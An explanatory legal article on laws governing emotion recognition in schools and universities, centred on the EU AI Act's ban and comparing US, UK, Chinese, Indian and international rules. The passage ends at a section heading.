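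Lawyers disagree about the main reason for the ban. Some commentators argue that lawmakers relied too heavily on the weak science behind emotion recognition, because that justification could disappear once the technology improves. In *Teaching without emotions*, the Polish privacy lawyer Mateusz Kupiec replies that even a perfectly accurate system would give schools a form of surveillance that students can hardly see or contest. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* also calls unequal power the main reason.

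The scope of the ban supports the view that it addresses unequal power. A shop or call centre can still use emotion recognition on customers without breaking Article 5(1)(f), although a customer's face is no easier to interpret than a student's. Poor accuracy therefore cannot explain why the ban covers students but not customers. A difference in power can explain it, since a customer can usually go elsewhere.

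Accuracy may still affect how long the ban lasts. The Commission must assess every year whether the list of banned practices needs changing, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the current Act. A much more accurate system would give vendors an argument for removing this practice from the list. For now, even a system proven right 99% of the time would be banned, because Article 5(1)(f) has no accuracy threshold.

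### Marketing, supply and use

The ban binds both the provider, which develops a system and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. Placing a system on the market means supplying it commercially in the EU for the first time, including through the cloud, whether or not the customer pays. Putting it into service includes building a system in-house and starting to use it. If a Hong Kong company sold a homework app with emotion recognition to an Irish school, the company could break the ban as provider and the school as deployer. A university that built and used its own system would be both provider and deployer.

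"Use" is the broadest of the three terms. The European Commission counts misuse as use, so a school that uses AI to infer students' emotions breaks the ban even if its contract with the vendor forbids doing so. The same applies to general-purpose systems. If a teacher uploaded a class photograph to a chatbot and asked which students look bored, the school would be using AI to infer emotions, even if the provider's terms of use exclude such requests. The school is responsible rather than the teacher, as long as the teacher was working within its procedures and under its control.

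A system installed before February 2025 gets no exemption, because the ban covers continued use.

The AI Act has a limited exemption for research. It does not apply to systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, or to testing before a system reaches the market. The testing exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions. The Commission gives the example of a city that recruits volunteers to try out face recognition in the streets during carnival, which has to follow the Act's rules for such systems. The testing exclusion would not have covered Nguyen and colleagues' trial in three working Vietnamese schools if it had taken place in the EU. The researchers would have needed to show that they had built the system only for research, which is hard to argue once teachers use the output to run lessons.

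### Emotions, expressions and physical states

Recital 18 gives an illustrative list of eleven emotions, from happiness and anger to contempt and amusement, that does not include boredom, confusion or attention. The European Commission reads "emotions" widely, however. It names inferring students' interest and attention as a banned use, and it would not accept a vendor's claim to detect an "angry attitude" rather than anger. *Prohibited practices*, a summary by Germany's federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, also gives a system that monitors the attention of students or teachers as an example of a banned use.

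Attention is the example a vendor is most likely to contest, because it is not obviously an emotion. A student can attend closely to a lesson without feeling anything in particular. The vendor could add that the Commission wants the bans interpreted narrowly because they carry the highest fines, which is hard to reconcile with its wide reading of "emotions". The argument is reasonable, and a court might accept it. But a school that bought an attention monitor on that basis would be relying on a court to reject the one official example that describes the product exactly.

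The ban does not cover detecting visible expressions or movements unless they are used to infer an emotion. Software that counts how often newsreaders smile does not recognise emotions, but software that concludes they are happy does. The ban would cover a report that Mai, the invented student, was angry, but not a report that her brow was lowered. It would also cover her engagement score, because the software calculated it partly from emotion readings.

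Physical states such as pain and fatigue do not count as emotions, so the ban probably does not cover a system that detects that a student has fallen asleep, but it does cover one that reports the same student as bored. The Future of Privacy Forum warns that this distinction is hard to draw, because tiredness produces expressions that look like emotions. It also says it is unclear whether a mood counts as an emotion.

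Vendors may offer to show the teacher only a class average, but this is unlikely to take the system outside the ban if the software reads each face first. In its guidelines on banned practices, the European Commission says that a system measuring the general noise and mood of a crowd does not infer any particular person's emotions, but that one looking for many angry faces may do so. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) similarly class a concert system that screens individuals to judge the audience's mood as emotion recognition. A microphone that measures how loud a classroom is would be different because it does not infer any individual's emotions.

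In the same draft, the Commission also counts a system as emotion recognition when only the user sees the result, as with a smartwatch that tells its wearer whether they seem sad or bored. By that reasoning, Luján-Mora's Moodle tool would count too because it infers emotions, even though analysing faces on students' own devices reduces the risk of a data leak.

### Biometric data

The European Commission interprets the ban in Article 5(1)(f) as applying only to systems that use biometric data. The article does not mention this condition. The Commission takes it from the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system, so that the ban and the Act's other rules on emotion recognition cover the same technology. The Act defines biometric data as personal data that result from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Facial images, voice, posture,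 heartbeat and typing rhythm all qualify.

Under the Commission's reading, a vendor cannot avoid the ban by showing that its software does not identify anyone. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, defines biometric data more narrowly, and its definition does depend on identification. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that, under Recital 14 of the AI Act, biometric data should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR. If a court applied the GDPR's definition, many emotion recognition systems would escape the ban. Because that would defeat much of the ban's purpose, the Commission's reading is the safer one to plan on.

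Written text is not biometric data, so the ban does not cover a program that judges from forum posts whether students are frustrated with a course. It probably doesn't cover a tutoring program that infers confusion from wrong answers and requests for help either, but it would if the program inferred confusion from the rhythm of a student's typing. Intel's experimental system combined faces with keyboard and mouse use, and the use of faces alone would bring it under the ban. Schools therefore have another reason to ask how well a product works with the camera off, because turning it off may also make the product lawful.

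### Education institutions

The ban covers public and private education institutions at every level, for students of any age, online and in person. The European Commission includes vocational schools and continuing training. It also extends the ban to applicants, so a university may not use emotion recognition in admission tests. An education institution normally has accreditation or other approval from the authorities and can often award certificates.

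Private tutoring companies are harder to classify. A company that has no accreditation and awards no certificates lacks both features the Commission mentions. Kupiec would ask instead whether the company has authority over its learners, and a company whose customers can leave at any time has little. But if the company also uses cameras to infer its tutors' emotions, the workplace part of the ban applies regardless. Schools can face the same issue, because a system that evaluates teaching from classroom video, as one Chinese university's does, may be inferring the emotions of employees.

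The two versions of the language app example use the same technology and differ only in the school's role. The Commission does not address intermediate cases, such as an app that a school recommends or pays for but does not require. A reasonable test is whether a student could refuse to use the app without losing marks, teaching or help. A school would struggle to convince people that an app is optional if homework set in it counts towards a grade.

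The Commission added the exception for role-play through its interpretation of Article 5(1)(f), whose text excepts only medical and safety reasons. It presumably did so because practice results do not exploit unequal power if nobody uses them against a trainee, but a court might disagree. Kupiec accepts the exception but warns that practice results can later be used in decisions about a learner. A drama school relying on the exception should keep the results out of student records and away from anyone who grades the students.

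### Medical and safety reasons

The European Commission interprets both exceptions narrowly. It takes therapeutic use to mean the use of medical devices with a CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements. General monitoring of wellbeing, stress or satisfaction does not qualify, nor does a system intended to detect depression or burnout in an education institution.

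The Commission excludes depression but also mentions detecting it as one use of the technology in healthcare. The difference seems to depend on who uses the technology and why. The Commission says the ban does not cover a medical practitioner who uses emotion recognition while examining a patient. A doctor at a university clinic might also fall outside the ban, although the Commission does not discuss such clinics. A university that screened its whole student body through webcams would be monitoring people who had not come to it as patients.

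Support for autistic students falls within the medical exception. The Commission has in mind tools that help a student understand other people's emotions, so the software would read the faces of classmates and teachers, who have no medical need for it. The Commission also leaves open whether such a tool must be a certified medical device. A school should ask the vendor for that certification and limit the tool to the student and the situations that require it. The exception does not cover software that scores autistic students' own engagement.

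The safety exception covers protecting life and health. It does not cover preventing theft or fraud, so a school cannot use it to justify detecting exam cheating. At work, an employer may measure stress or lack of concentration where it creates a specific danger, for example around dangerous machines or chemicals. A vocational college could make the same argument for its metal workshop, but not for a history classroom. Software that infers from a student's voice or gestures that the student is furious and about to become violent is emotion recognition, so a school could use it only under the conditions of the safety exception.

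Those conditions require that the system be strictly necessary, limited in time and in the number of people it covers, and used only if no less intrusive method would achieve the same purpose. The Commission suggests getting a written expert opinion beforehand. It also rules out using the data for anything else, so readings from the workshop could not be used in a report on the student's effort.

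Kupiec doubts that many systems would be lawful even then. The GDPR still requires personal data to be accurate enough for their purpose, and he argues that no one can verify inner feelings well enough to meet that standard. This objection is strong against classroom products but weaker against a medical device whose maker has tested it against clinical diagnoses, because the device then has to match the diagnosis rather than a feeling.

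Consent is not an exception to the ban, so the system would be unlawful even if every student and parent signed a form. A newer ban in the same article makes it easier to see that lawmakers left this exception out deliberately. The ban on AI-generated intimate images of real people, which took effect on 2 December 2026, does not apply if the person depicted has given explicit consent.

### A counter of raised heads

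A university in the EU that bought software to count raised heads, like the system Nanjing University used until November 2026, would be using an AI system in an education institution with no medical or safety purpose. The software would probably also process biometric data, because it has to analyse the head positions of students who can be identified from the video, even if it stores only the total. The remaining question is whether it infers an emotion.

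Software that only counts raised heads is not an emotion recognition system under the AI Act, because Recital 18 excludes the mere detection of head movements from the definition. If the vendor renames the count "attention rate", the calculation stays the same, but the vendor is now claiming to show a mental state, and the European Commission lists inferring attention as a banned use. The provider's instructions and sales materials matter as well as the on-screen label, because the Act treats what they say as part of a system's intended purpose. A counter with a neutral display is therefore still a doubtful purchase if its brochure promises to reveal bored students.

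How the university uses the count can raise the same problem. Suppose the display shows only the count, but the dean's office treats any lecture below 70% as one that failed to interest the students. The university could argue that the dean's office, rather than the software, draws this conclusion. That argument is weak if, as Kupiec thinks, "use" depends on how an institution relies on a system in its routines. It is weakest where staff apply the 70% rule automatically, because no one then judges whether students lowered their heads from lack of interest or to take notes.

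A university that only wants to know how full its lecture halls are can avoid the problem by counting people instead. It should call the figure only a headcount, keep it separate from students' names, and not use it to judge interest. Using the headcount to evaluate lecturers would raise a separate issue, because the Act classes AI systems for monitoring and evaluating employees' performance as high-risk.

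### Intentions and secondary features

For exam software, it matters whether the ban covers inferring intentions as well as emotions. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers "emotions or intentions", but Article 5(1)(f) and Recital 44 mention only emotions. The European Commission reads the ban as covering intentions too, to match the definition. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Dutch data protection authority also reads it this way. The Forum doubts that the ban covers intentions and notes that neither the Act nor the Commission explains what an intention is. Article 5(1)(f) does not contain the word "intentions", although Kupiec writes that it covers them explicitly.

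Whether the ban covers intentions matters because cheating involves an intention. If it does, software may report that a student looked away from the screen for nine seconds, but reporting that the student probably intends to cheat could be unlawful. Kupiec favours this protective reading. The Commission has not taken its own position that far. It accepts eye tracking in online exams to detect unauthorised material, and in its 2026 draft it classes software that looks for patterns of behaviour suggesting cheating as high-risk, which would make no sense if it considered all such software banned.

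The wording supports the Forum's position, as does the principle that bans with heavy fines should be read narrowly. Without waiting for a court ruling, an exam provider can buy software that records events, such as a second face or a glance off-screen, and leave any conclusion about intent to a person who has seen the video.

The Forum also finds it unclear whether the ban covers products that detect emotions only as a secondary function, such as a meeting transcription tool or an exam monitor that can also infer emotions. The Commission's exam example is clear enough for a feature that is switched on, since eye tracking falls under the ban once the school also uses the system to detect emotions. It is less clear whether the ban covers a feature that nobody uses. The Commission suggests in a footnote that the capability to infer emotions may be enough for the ban on placing a product on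 the market to apply. But it also accepts that providers of general-purpose systems may not know where customers will use them, and expects those providers to exclude banned uses in their terms and act on reports of misuse.

The danger for a school is that someone turns on the emotion recognition feature. The school should ask the vendor to remove it, or at least to disable it so that teachers cannot turn it back on, and should put this in the contract.

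### Duties for systems outside the ban

Emotion recognition that falls outside the ban, including tools for autistic students and for role-play training, is nearly always high-risk under the AI Act. High-risk systems are lawful, but the provider has to manage risks, check the quality of the data and make human oversight possible. The deployer has to follow the instructions, oversee the system and, in some cases, assess its effect on fundamental rights.

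Exam monitoring is high-risk even without emotion recognition if its purpose is to detect prohibited behaviour during tests. In its 2026 draft, the European Commission describes two exceptions. One is software that checks whether the person taking the exam is the registered candidate, provided a human decides what to do about a mismatch. The other is software that a human proctor uses to confirm an existing suspicion. Neither exception applies if the system profiles students. Adding a human reviewer is not enough to take a system out of the high-risk category. A system that qualifies for an exception can still fall under the ban if it infers emotions.

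Deployers must also tell people clearly, no later than their first exposure, that an emotion recognition system is operating. The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* stresses that this notice does not make a banned use lawful. A school therefore cannot avoid the ban by putting a sign on the classroom door, any more than it can by collecting consent forms. According to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), the Commission will formally adopt its guidelines on this duty once all translations are ready, but the duty already applies.

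Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed some of the dates in July 2026. It left the ban on inferring emotions as it was, and it also created a new ground for using sensitive data to test systems for bias. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text gives this timetable:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The ban on inferring emotions in education and at work |
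| 2 August 2025 | The rules on fines for breaking the ban |
| 2 August 2026 | The duty to tell people about emotion recognition |
| 2 December 2027 | The main duties for high-risk emotion recognition and exam monitoring, originally due on 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2030 | The deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Other high-risk systems already on the market before 2 December 2027 come under the new duties only if their design changes significantly after that date. The postponement is a grace period only for systems that were already lawful, although a vendor may present it as one for emotion recognition in schools in general.

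### Fines and enforcement

A provider or deployer that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or, if it is a company, up to 7% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €1 billion could therefore be fined up to €70 million. Each member state decides whether its authorities can fine public bodies, and how much. A state school that breaks the ban may therefore risk a large fine in one country and none in another, although it is breaking the law in both.

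National market surveillance authorities, which also police product safety, enforce the ban. Member states had to designate them by 2 August 2025. The authorities can act on their own initiative or after a complaint. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation, including a student or parent, may complain. If a case affects several countries, the European Commission can decide whether the system is banned.

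The Future of Privacy Forum gives no example of a fine or order under Article 5(1)(f). It discusses the Budapest Bank case, which dates from 2022, before the AI Act existed. The Hungarian data protection authority found that the bank had broken the GDPR by using AI to analyse the emotions of employees and customers in recorded calls, and ordered it to stop analysing emotions. The authority emphasised that employees are in a subordinate position, which is close to the reasoning behind the ban. But the case concerned voice analysis at a bank under a different law, so it gives little guidance on how an authority would treat an attention score or a class average. A school with a borderline system should ask its national authority about newer decisions and record the answer.

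## Checking the rules outside the European Union

The United States, the United Kingdom, China and India have no nationwide equivalent of the EU's ban on inferring emotions from students' faces. Other rules may still apply, so a school in any of these countries needs to know whether a narrower ban exists, whose consent it needs, how long it can keep the data and who can enforce the rules.

Lawmakers wrote many of these rules with face recognition in mind, so they may not cover a system that infers emotions without identifying anyone. Suppose a school stores the engagement score of 49 that the software gave Mai, the fourteen-year-old who frowned at a maths problem. A law on face recognition does not cover the score, because the software did not use her face to identify her. A law on personal data covers it if the school can link it to her, for example through a seating plan. A law on assessing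 students' emotions covers the score whether or not anyone can link it to her.

### Federal law in the United States

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) of 1974 applies to schools and universities that receive federal education funding. It protects education records, meaning records that relate directly to a student and that the school or someone acting for it maintains. Mai's stored score would be an education record whatever technology produced it. A class average that reveals nothing about any one student would not be an education record, nor would a reading that appears on the teacher's screen but that nobody saves.

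FERPA regulates what a school discloses rather than what it collects, so it does not require consent for the camera. A school normally needs written consent to give identifiable records to outsiders. But it can share them with a vendor without consent, treating the vendor as a "school official", if the vendor does work that staff would otherwise do, uses the records only for that work and lets the school control how they are handled. Parents can see the records and ask the school to correct inaccurate ones, and these rights pass to students when they turn 18 or enter university. Mai's parents could object to a record that she was angry, though the school might reply that the record accurately shows what the software reported.

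FERPA sets no general deadline for deleting records. The Department of Education enforces the law and can ultimately withdraw funding. The Supreme Court ruled in Gonzaga University v. Doe (2002) that students cannot sue under it.

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) protects children under 13, so it would not cover Mai. Companies that run websites or online services aimed at children, or that knowingly collect children's data online, must notify parents and get their verifiable consent. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the act, added biometric identifiers to its COPPA rule in 2025 and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes.

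The FTC first proposed a definition of biometric identifiers that would have covered many emotion readings, because it included data derived from a child's voice, gait or face (*Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule*, 2025). Companies objected that such data do not always identify a child, and some warned of the effect on educational products. The FTC dropped derived data from the definition but kept face templates, which are numerical descriptions that can distinguish one face from another. A reading such as "anger, 0.14" is therefore not a biometric identifier on its own, but a face template that the software creates while producing it is. A vendor cannot avoid the rule by promising never to match the template to a name, because the FTC refused to limit the definition to identifiers that companies use for recognition.

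A company may need consent even if it creates no template. The rule has long treated a photograph or video of a child as personal information, so a company that streams a pupil's webcam video to its servers is collecting personal information. Other information collected from a child also becomes personal information once the company combines it with an identifier. The FTC excluded inferences drawn from sources other than the child, but that exclusion does not cover an emotion inferred from the child's own face.

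It is less clear whether COPPA covers software that analyses images only on the child's device. Some companies argued that a photo processed this way is never collected online, and the FTC did not settle the point. It is also unclear whether COPPA covers a fixed classroom camera if no online service collects the images.

The FTC had proposed specific rules for schools but held them back because the Department of Education was planning changes to FERPA. Under the FTC's existing guidance, a school can consent on parents' behalf if the company uses the data only for the school's educational purposes. Data Protection Report's *FTC's COPPA Rule Changes Include AI Training Consent Requirement* (2025) notes that the FTC's commentary also requires consent for use in AI training. A school should therefore not assume that permission to run a product also lets the vendor use pupils' faces to train AI.

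The amended rule bars companies from keeping children's data indefinitely. According to Keller and Heckman's *FTC Finalizes Updates to Children's Privacy Rule*, a company's written retention policy must state a time period, but the rule sets no specific maximum. Both the FTC and state attorneys general can enforce COPPA, but parents cannot sue under it.

### State laws on students' emotions and faces

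Kansas and Tennessee regulate emotion readings more directly than federal law does. The Kansas Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 367*, from 2014, requires written consent from a parent, or from the student if an adult, before a school district may "use any device or mechanism to assess a student's physiological or emotional state". The bill lists biometric data collection separately, so the rule on emotional states applies even if the system cannot identify anyone. The Kansas Statutes' *Student Records* (2025) still include the section under the heading "Collection of biometric data prohibited", although the text allows collection with consent.

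The Kansas rule is wider than the EU ban in one respect, because it covers physiological states such as fatigue, which the European Commission does not count as emotions. But it applies only to public school districts, not to private schools, universities or companies that sell homework apps to families. The attorney general and district attorneys can take violations to court, although the bill mentions injunctions only against unlawful disclosure of student data.

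Tennessee's law took effect in the same year. The Tennessee Code's *Written consent required prior to collection of certain individual student biometric data* (2014) explicitly covers analysis of facial expressions, posture, eye-tracking, pulse and brain waves. State agencies and educational institutions must get written consent before collecting such data about individual students, unless state or federal law explicitly requires it. They also may not accept a grant that would require them to break this rule. A product that recorded only each student's posture would need consent in Tennessee, whereas the EU ban does not cover visible movements that nobody uses to infer an emotion.

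New York's rule is stricter but covers a different technology. As Privacy International notes, the state has banned face recognition in schools. The education commissioner issued the ban in September 2023 under a 2020 state law. It covers public and private schools but not universities, and it applies even if parents consent. The law defines face recognition as a tool that helps to identify a person uniquely or to verify who they are. The ban would therefore cover a classroom system that recognises students by their faces and then scores their mood, but not one that only scores their mood.

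Some security products could fall into the same gap. In its *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition under EU AI Act* (2024), EPIC, a US privacy organisation that wants to ban emotion recognition everywhere, mentions companies that have supplied schools in Florida and New York with face and gesture recognition to detect "aggression". New York's face recognition ban would apply if such a system compared faces with a list of excluded visitors, but not if it only rated how aggressive someone looked. The commissioner left decisions about biometric technologies other than face recognition to schools, which have to consider privacy, civil rights, effectiveness and parents' views.

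### Illinois and the remote proctoring lawsuits

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 is the US law that vendors have most reason to fear, because individuals can sue under it. *Navigating the Financial-Institution Exemption under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act* (Lopez and Hasan, 2026) sets out its main duties. A private organisation must publish a policy on keeping and destroying biometric data, get informed written consent before collecting the data and protect them with reasonable security. It must destroy the data once the purpose for collecting them is fulfilled or within three years of the person's last contact with the organisation, whichever comes first. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one.

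Until 2024, courts counted every scan as a separate violation. If a proctoring company had negligently scanned 200 students in 30 exams each, the 6,000 violations could have cost it $6 million. The legislature then limited damages to one violation per person, which would reduce the total to $200,000. In April 2026, the federal Seventh Circuit appeals court applied that limit to older cases too (Sidley, *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively*, 2026). A company with many users can still face a large bill.

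Whether the act covers software that infers emotions without identifying anyone depends on two definitions. The lawyers Willner and Murphy explain that "biometric identifiers" include a scan of face geometry, while "biometric information" is information based on such an identifier and used to identify someone. Only the second definition expressly mentions use for identification. A student could therefore argue that measuring the corners of her mouth and eyes is enough for the act to apply, while the vendor could reply that an "identifier" must be able to identify her.

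So far, employees and job applicants have brought the closest cases. In *Wilk v. Brainshark, Inc* (2021), Lori Wilk sued over software that scored salespeople's training videos. She quoted the company's description of analysing faces for eight emotions in every second of video. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois refused to dismiss the case in *Wilk v. Brainshark, Inc* (2022). Six job applicants also sued HireVue, which sells video interview software, over an assessment that used thousands of data points to judge qualities such as emotional intelligence. In *Deyerler v. HireVue, Inc* (2024), the same court held that alleging the collection of face geometry was enough at that stage. Neither decision established that reading emotions violates the act, because a court considering dismissal assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true.

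Another federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, took the vendor's side of the argument in *Zellmer v. Meta*, a case about Facebook's face scans. *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit* (Goldman, 2024) quotes the court's conclusion that face scans "are not covered by BIPA if they cannot identify a person". The decision does not bind courts in Illinois. *Identifiable to Whom?* (Ferrero, 2025) reports that lower courts have interpreted the decision narrowly and ask whether the company that collected the data can itself identify the person.

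In a school, the vendor can often identify the student behind a face scan. If Mai logs in with her name before the webcam starts, the company can connect the scan to her even if the emotion software never does. A vendor relying on *Zellmer* would have a better case if it received no names or logins and kept no measurements that could distinguish one face from another.

Keeping the data on students' own devices is a stronger defence. Mayer Brown's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Does Not Reach Biometric Data That Remains* (2026) describes a case about Samsung phones, whose photo app created face templates and grouped pictures of the same person. The court held in 2026 that a company possesses or collects biometric data only if it controls them, and the plaintiffs had not plausibly alleged that Samsung could access, change or use the templates. The court assumed that the act covered such templates,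 so it did not settle whether identification is necessary. Bloomberg Law's *Hyundai Defeats Privacy Suit Over Driver Alertness System Data* (2025) reports that a judge used similar reasoning in 2025 to dismiss a suit over a car camera that checks whether drivers are watching the road.

The Samsung decision would help the maker of a tool like Luján-Mora's, which analyses faces on the student's own device. It would help less if the tool sent face measurements to a teacher or a company server. The court also noted that Samsung had not forced anyone to photograph faces. A student, however, may have to turn on a webcam to take an exam.

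Many educational institutions are exempt from the act. It does not cover state or local government bodies, including public schools and most public universities, and their contractors may be exempt too. The state's school code requires public school districts to get written permission before collecting biometric information, but only if they collect it to identify people. The privacy act also exempts financial institutions that are subject to a federal law on financial privacy. Universities lend money to students, and Northwestern University persuaded a federal court that this made it a financial institution.

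DePaul University succeeded with the same argument after a student sued over Respondus Monitor, a remote proctoring tool, according to Maatman, Riley and Karasik's *Illinois Federal Court Holds Private University Is Exempt From BIPA Regulations* (2022). But Goodwin's *Banking on an Exemption* (2023) describes disagreement over whether universities qualify. On 28 August 2026, the Seventh Circuit held that a company supplying voice identification to a financial planning firm was also exempt, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Cisneros v. Nuance Communications, Inc* (2026). A proctoring company working for an exempt university could claim the exemption on similar grounds, although a court might not accept that exam supervision is close enough to financial services.

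The proctoring suits are better evidence of what a dispute costs than of how the act applies to emotion recognition. In *BIPA Settlement*, Respondus told customers that students had sued nearly a dozen Illinois universities that used its software. The company denied storing biometric information or breaking the law, but it settled after spending more than $1 million on legal fees, before any court had examined the merits. Goodwin describes these cases as typically concerning software that checked students' identities. They do not settle whether a company would also be liable for inferring that a student looked nervous. On that question, the act matters most to private schools that do not lend money and to companies that sell directly to them or to families.

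### United Kingdom

The EU ban does not cover a school in the United Kingdom that buys its software from a British company, but the school's use of students' personal data falls under the UK GDPR, which Britain kept after leaving the EU. Video of identifiable students is personal data even if the software never identifies them by name, and so is an emotion score that the school can link to a student. The law applies even if the video is deleted after a second, because analysing it already counts as processing.

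Biometric data get extra protection under the UK GDPR only when an organisation uses them to identify someone uniquely. A classroom emotion score does not automatically qualify, although an inference about anxiety or depression may be health data, which also get extra protection. For its legal basis, a state school would more likely rely on its public task of providing education than on consent. It would then have to show that it needs to analyse faces to perform that task, which is difficult because the evidence that emotion readings improve learning is weak.

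The UK GDPR lets a school keep personal data only for as long as it needs them, but sets no fixed time limit. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, can order an organisation to stop processing personal data and can fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Individuals can also claim compensation in court.

In October 2022 the ICO issued an unusually strong warning about emotion analysis. Its deputy commissioner, Stephen Bonner, called the technology immature and doubted it would ever work. The regulator had not yet seen an emotion recognition product that complied with data protection law, and it threatened to investigate organisations that used such tools irresponsibly. The warning is not a ban, and a vendor could try to prove its product is an exception. A school that bought the product would have to explain in its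 impact assessment why the warning did not apply.

The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published guidance on biometric recognition in February 2024. The guidance covers systems that identify people, so a vendor that follows it has not shown that inferring emotions is lawful. In June 2025 the ICO published a strategy on AI and biometrics in which it promised to set a high bar for inferring emotions or intentions from people's physical characteristics or behaviour.

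England and Wales have a more specific law for schools, but it has the same gap as New York's ban. The Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 requires schools and colleges to notify parents and get written consent from at least one before processing the biometric information of anyone under 18. If the child refuses, the school has to stop and offer an alternative, even if both parents agreed. The act covers only information that can identify someone and that the school collects for a biometric recognition system. A school therefore needs a parent's written consent for a fingerprint reader in the canteen, but not, under this act, for a camera that scores a child's mood without recognising the child.

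### China

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, covers information about identifiable people. It gives extra protection to sensitive personal information, which includes biometric information and all personal information about children under 14. An organisation may process such data only if it has a specific purpose and the processing is sufficiently necessary. If it relies on consent, it must get separate consent for this processing, and a parent or guardian must consent for children under 14. A public body may not need consent for processing that is necessary for its legal duties, and a school might argue that teaching is one of them.

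An emotion reading of a twelve-year-old is therefore sensitive if the school can link it to the child. Mai has just passed the age limit, so her school could argue that a score that does not identify her is not biometric information. But the law also treats information as sensitive if a leak or misuse could easily harm someone's dignity, and a record of a teenager's moods could qualify.

The law limits storage to the shortest period necessary for the purpose. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, leads enforcement and can impose fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover for serious violations. Individuals can also sue, and the organisation must then prove it was not at fault.

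More detailed rules on face recognition took effect on 1 June 2025. They generally require organisations to keep face data on the recognition device and not to send them over the internet without separate consent or a legal basis. An organisation may not make face recognition the only way to verify someone's identity if another method would work. Once it stores the face data of 100,000 people, it must register with the authorities. The rules define face recognition as using face data to identify an individual, so they probably do not cover a system that only infers emotions. If a classroom product also uses face recognition to take attendance, the rules would cover that function.

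Chinese government policy encourages schools to collect more data. The Ministry of Education's *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026), issued in April with four other government bodies, calls for analysing classroom teaching behaviour, building digital records and profiles of students, and expanding "intelligent proctoring". It also proposes devices to monitor and assess students in special education. A vendor could present emotion recognition as one way to carry out the plan, but could not truthfully claim that the plan calls for it, because it never mentions faces or emotions.

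Earlier official documents are more explicit. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Education Experiment* describes a 2025 white paper from the ministry and another from the technology company Alibaba Cloud. Alibaba's paper praises a primary school in Chengdu that uses cameras to record pupils' expressions and analyse their attention, and one in Beijing that monitors pupils' emotional states. It also praises a school in Wuhan where an AI assessment of more than 800 students flagged 15 for unhealthy emotional fluctuations and three for serious psychological problems. According to ChinaTalk, the ministry's paper contains similar examples, and such descriptions are partly propaganda. They show what the authorities and vendors want to promote, but are poor evidence of how well the systems work or how many schools have them.

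Official encouragement does not replace a legal basis, so a school following the 2026 plan still has to comply with the personal information law. According to ChinaTalk, the ministry's white papers signal priorities and impose no legal requirements. The plan lists leaks of private information among the problems to prevent and calls for rules on smart devices in schools, but it sets no consent requirement or storage period. A school may also face opposition from students, as Nanjing University did in 2026.

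### India

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 does not mention emotion recognition, but its ban on tracking children (anyone under 18) or monitoring their behaviour could cover it. The ban does not depend on biometric data or identification by face, so a system that recorded every time a student frowned would be hard to defend if the record could be linked to that student. The Act also requires organisations to get verifiable consent from a parent before processing a child's data.

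But India's government has exempted schools. Under rules it published in November 2025, an educational institution needs no parental consent and may monitor behaviour for its educational activities or its students' safety. This is almost the opposite of the EU's approach, under which a school may not require a language app that infers emotions, but a learner may choose one privately. In India, a school could argue that the same app is part of its educational activities, whereas a company selling it to families would need to show that it counts as an educational institution itself.

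Even under the exemption, the act prohibits processing that is likely to harm a child's wellbeing, and the monitoring has to serve the school's own purposes. The exemption would not cover a vendor that used the recordings to develop another product, or a school that sold the scores to advertisers. The act treats most university students as adults, so their universities cannot rely on the special rules for children and need the student's own consent or another ground in the act.

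These duties do not apply until May 2027, because the 2025 rules gave organisations 18 months to prepare. Until then, rules from 2011 require companies to get consent for sensitive data, but define biometrics as technologies that measure the body for authentication. The new act requires organisations to erase personal data once the purpose for holding it ends, although the 2025 rules require them to keep data and processing logs for at least a year for certain government purposes. The Data Protection Board of India will enforce the act and can impose fines of up to 2 billion rupees for breaking the rules on children's data. Parents can complain to the board but cannot sue for compensation under the act.

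Indian authorities are expanding face recognition in schools. Privacy International reports that the state of Karnataka plans to use it to take attendance in more than 52,000 schools, with a link to the database that verifies who receives free midday meals. The plan does not include emotion recognition, but if a school later added it to the same cameras, a family that objected might risk losing the meals.

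### International positions

The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, has addressed emotion recognition more directly than any other international body. In January 2021 the committee responsible for its data protection treaty, Convention 108, issued guidelines on facial recognition. They also discuss "affect recognition", the attempt to detect personality, feelings or mental health from the face. The committee considers it very risky to link such readings to hiring, insurance or education, and wants governments to prohibit the practice. The prohibition would apply even where nobody is identified. The guidelines mention education only briefly, so it is unclear whether the prohibition would cover everyday lessons or only decisions such as admissions.

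The guidelines are not binding, but they carry some weight in the United Kingdom, which is a party to the treaty. A British school could cite them as a reason to reject a product, and a parent could cite them in a complaint to the ICO. The United States, China and India are not parties to the treaty.

In a 2024 report, the UN Special Rapporteur on the right to education, an independent expert who advises the UN, recommended that states ban face recognition in educational institutions. According to Privacy International, which had made a submission to the Rapporteur, the Rapporteur also urged states not to monitor students and staff in person or online. The recommended ban does not cover software that infers emotions without identifying anyone, but the broader call to avoid surveillance does. Neither recommendation is legally binding, so any legal duty on a school would have to come from national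 or state law.

### The rules compared

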